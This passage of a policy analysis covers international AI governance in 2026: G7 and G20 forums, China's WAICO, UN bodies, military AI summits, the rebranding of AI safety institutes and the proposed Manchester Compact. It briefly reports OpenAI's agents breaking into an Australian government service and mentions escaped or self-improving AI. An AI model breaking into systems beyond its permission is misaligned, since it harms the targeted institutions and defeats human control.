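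The Europeans had a particular reason to worry about access because, days before the lunch, the Trump administration had cut off Anthropic's two most powerful models worldwide, citing their hacking abilities. European officials spoke of the need to "recreate a circle of trust". The US government was asking its allies to join a coalition that would exclude China, just after showing that it could deny them access too. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* named the administration's willingness to act alone as one obstacle to such a coalition.

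Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to limit the forum to democracies, because the board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, including China and Russia. It includes them all because a banking crisis in one large economy can spread to the others, and an escaped AI model could spread in much the same way.

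The UN's dialogue is open to all its members and held its first session in July 2026. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts who assess evidence. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 28 signatories other than China are apparently the 28 partnerships that Asia Times mentioned. The founders included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more countries had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

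WAICO plans to train officials and engineers, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support open-source projects. Its founding agreement mentions AI risks, but SESEC does not list limits on frontier models among WAICO's priorities. Most members have little technology of their own, and SESEC leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt China's.

Formally, China cannot control the council's votes. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A valid decision requires at least 20 of the 29 founders to attend, and at a meeting of that size 14 votes would be enough. But the agreement takes effect once only three states have ratified it, so China and two close partners could set the early rules. China also hosts the headquarters and has most of the technology that other members want.

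India is the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies that stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technology and to India's poor relations with China. Indian companies still use Chinese open-weight models to save money, and Indian analysts worry about depending on either China or the United States.

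| Forum | Who takes part | Notable absences | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Vary from year to year | Voluntary declarations |
| G7 talks of June 2026 | Seven democracies, the EU and guests | China, Russia | A proposed forum on testing standards |
| UN dialogue and panel | All UN members; 40 experts | None by rule | Discussions and scientific reports |
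| WAICO | 37 states by August 2026 | United States, EU members, Britain, India, Japan | Training, technology sharing and possibly standards |

### Who refuses to sign

| Text | Support | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions | Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations | United States, Britain |
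| UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 | Adopted | Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained |
| Military AI summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 of 85 states attending | United States, China |
| Appointment of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | United States and Paraguay voted against |

Britain and the United States turned down the Paris declaration for almost opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson complained that it did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Vice-President JD Vance treated the rules themselves as a threat to American strength. He told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

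The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, show how such talks can lose support. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first text in 2023. The Japan Times (2024) reported that over 60 backed the second in 2024, but more than a third of the participants, including China and Israel, refused. Harjani and Liu (2026) write in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* that the third text, from A Coruña, was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed. They blame lost momentum, poor US-China relations and new strains between the United States and Europe, including the dispute over Greenland.

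The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments in A Coruña faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves while an adversary does not. The dilemma explains a refusal to accept burdensome limits better than it explains the refusal in A Coruña, because the text there was not legally binding and no longer included a proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

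The nuclear vote at the UN is harder to reconcile with earlier promises. Only a year before, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covered more than that decision, so a government could support the promise and still object to the resolution. Harjani and Liu think nuclear-armed states simply do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. The two presidents could each interpret their promise for themselves, whereas the General Assembly would keep returning to the subject.

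Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons because it considers existing law sufficient and wants the subject to stay in Geneva, where it can block consensus. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, which could only write reports, the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States may have objected because the panel's findings might later support rules.

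### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By December an international network of such institutes had also removed "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China, which was never a member of that network, had launched its own research network in February 2025 with "safety" in the name.

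The British institute's technical work changed less than its name. It kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million research programme on making models behave as intended. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The word "security" may even have helped the institute, because ministers find money for security more easily than for most other things.

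The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to assess rival countries' AI and to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Within months CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the Chinese models weaker and less secure, and it measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, and CAISI continued to work with the British institute. But a foreign government now has to consider whether a CAISI report is a safety warning, a sales argument for American models, or both.

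### Sovereignty and the United Nations

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He did not name a specific rule. Kratsios was more direct in New Delhi in February, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

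Xi said that day that AI should stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). China wants the UN to lead on AI governance and presents WAICO as a way to support it. In July, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security and asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", a clear reference to American export controls.

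China has its own reasons to want the UN to lead. Developing countries have a majority there, and many of them use Chinese technology or want to. China also gives up little by supporting the UN's AI bodies, which cannot restrict Chinese labs or inspect China's military. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, quoted by India's World, describes Chinese openness as openness to spreading Chinese capabilities, because China still controls data and information at home.

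The American and Chinese governments sound further apart in their speeches than in their decisions. In September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina under an American presidency. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a G20 document, calls on governments to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, to rely on existing law where possible and to cooperate voluntarily. China and Russia supported it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The wording gives the United States freedom for its companies and China freedom from foreign interference.

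Security exceptions benefit poorer countries less. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* argues that countries that neither build models nor regulate them effectively would gain the most from international standards but have the least power to insist on them. They cannot use their sovereignty to make a foreign lab test its model or report an escape.

### The Manchester Compact

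Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for the next attempt at common rules. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
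- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Attackers had just hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, probably using AI. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December, and Burnham offered the institute's help to other countries.

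Both powers could probably endorse the first guardrail, since Xi and Bessent have each spoken of human control. Incident reports would be harder to agree on, because the United States and China have not yet defined an incident for their own channel, and a warning to the whole G20 would expose a lab's weaknesses to 17 more countries. Independent checks would be harder still if the experts came from abroad. The last guardrail is easy to sign because it lets each country decide who the bad actors are, but for the same reason it would be of little use in a dispute between rivals.

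Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, writes that Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker. Britain has some claim to the role, since it brought China to Bletchley and its institute tests both American and Chinese models. But it refused to sign in Paris and is a close American intelligence ally, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that it can count on access to either power's best AI. Britain also wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That spares British companies from rules that others might not follow, but it leaves Burnham without a British law to offer as a model.

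Turobov (2025) analysed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI. He concludes that the G20 has insulated its AI work from great-power conflict. It may have done so by avoiding subjects the great powers would dispute. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any sentence it disliked. Britain could instead invite willing countries to sign a stricter text, but if the United States and China stayed out, the text would not cover most frontier models.

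### Whether the two powers should go first

The best argument for starting with Washington and Beijing is that companies in the two countries build nearly all frontier models, so no other group of governments could slow or test them all. Two governments can also discuss an accident or a flaw without telling everyone else. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) expected little from the September summit but argued that channels built now could support more serious coordination later.

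The excluded countries have good reasons to object. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government service, yet Australia has no place in the SI Dialogue. Two leading countries might also agree on limits that protect their lead, such as a ban on new frontier developers. Even some Chinese commentators fear rules that favour the powerful. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused Washington of using the bilateral talks to push global rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

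Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for both positions. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Other countries won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and nearly every state eventually joined. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Nearly all countries can therefore come to accept rules first drafted by two powers, but a country that considers the rules unfair may stay out and develop what they forbid.

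Washington and Beijing could set up an incident channel on their own, and other countries could join once it works. For a cap on training, the two would have to agree first, because no other country can make them accept one. But they would need other governments to help write the inspection rules before the cap took effect, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories produce the chips that inspectors would have to count, and data centres in other countries could host a forbidden training run.
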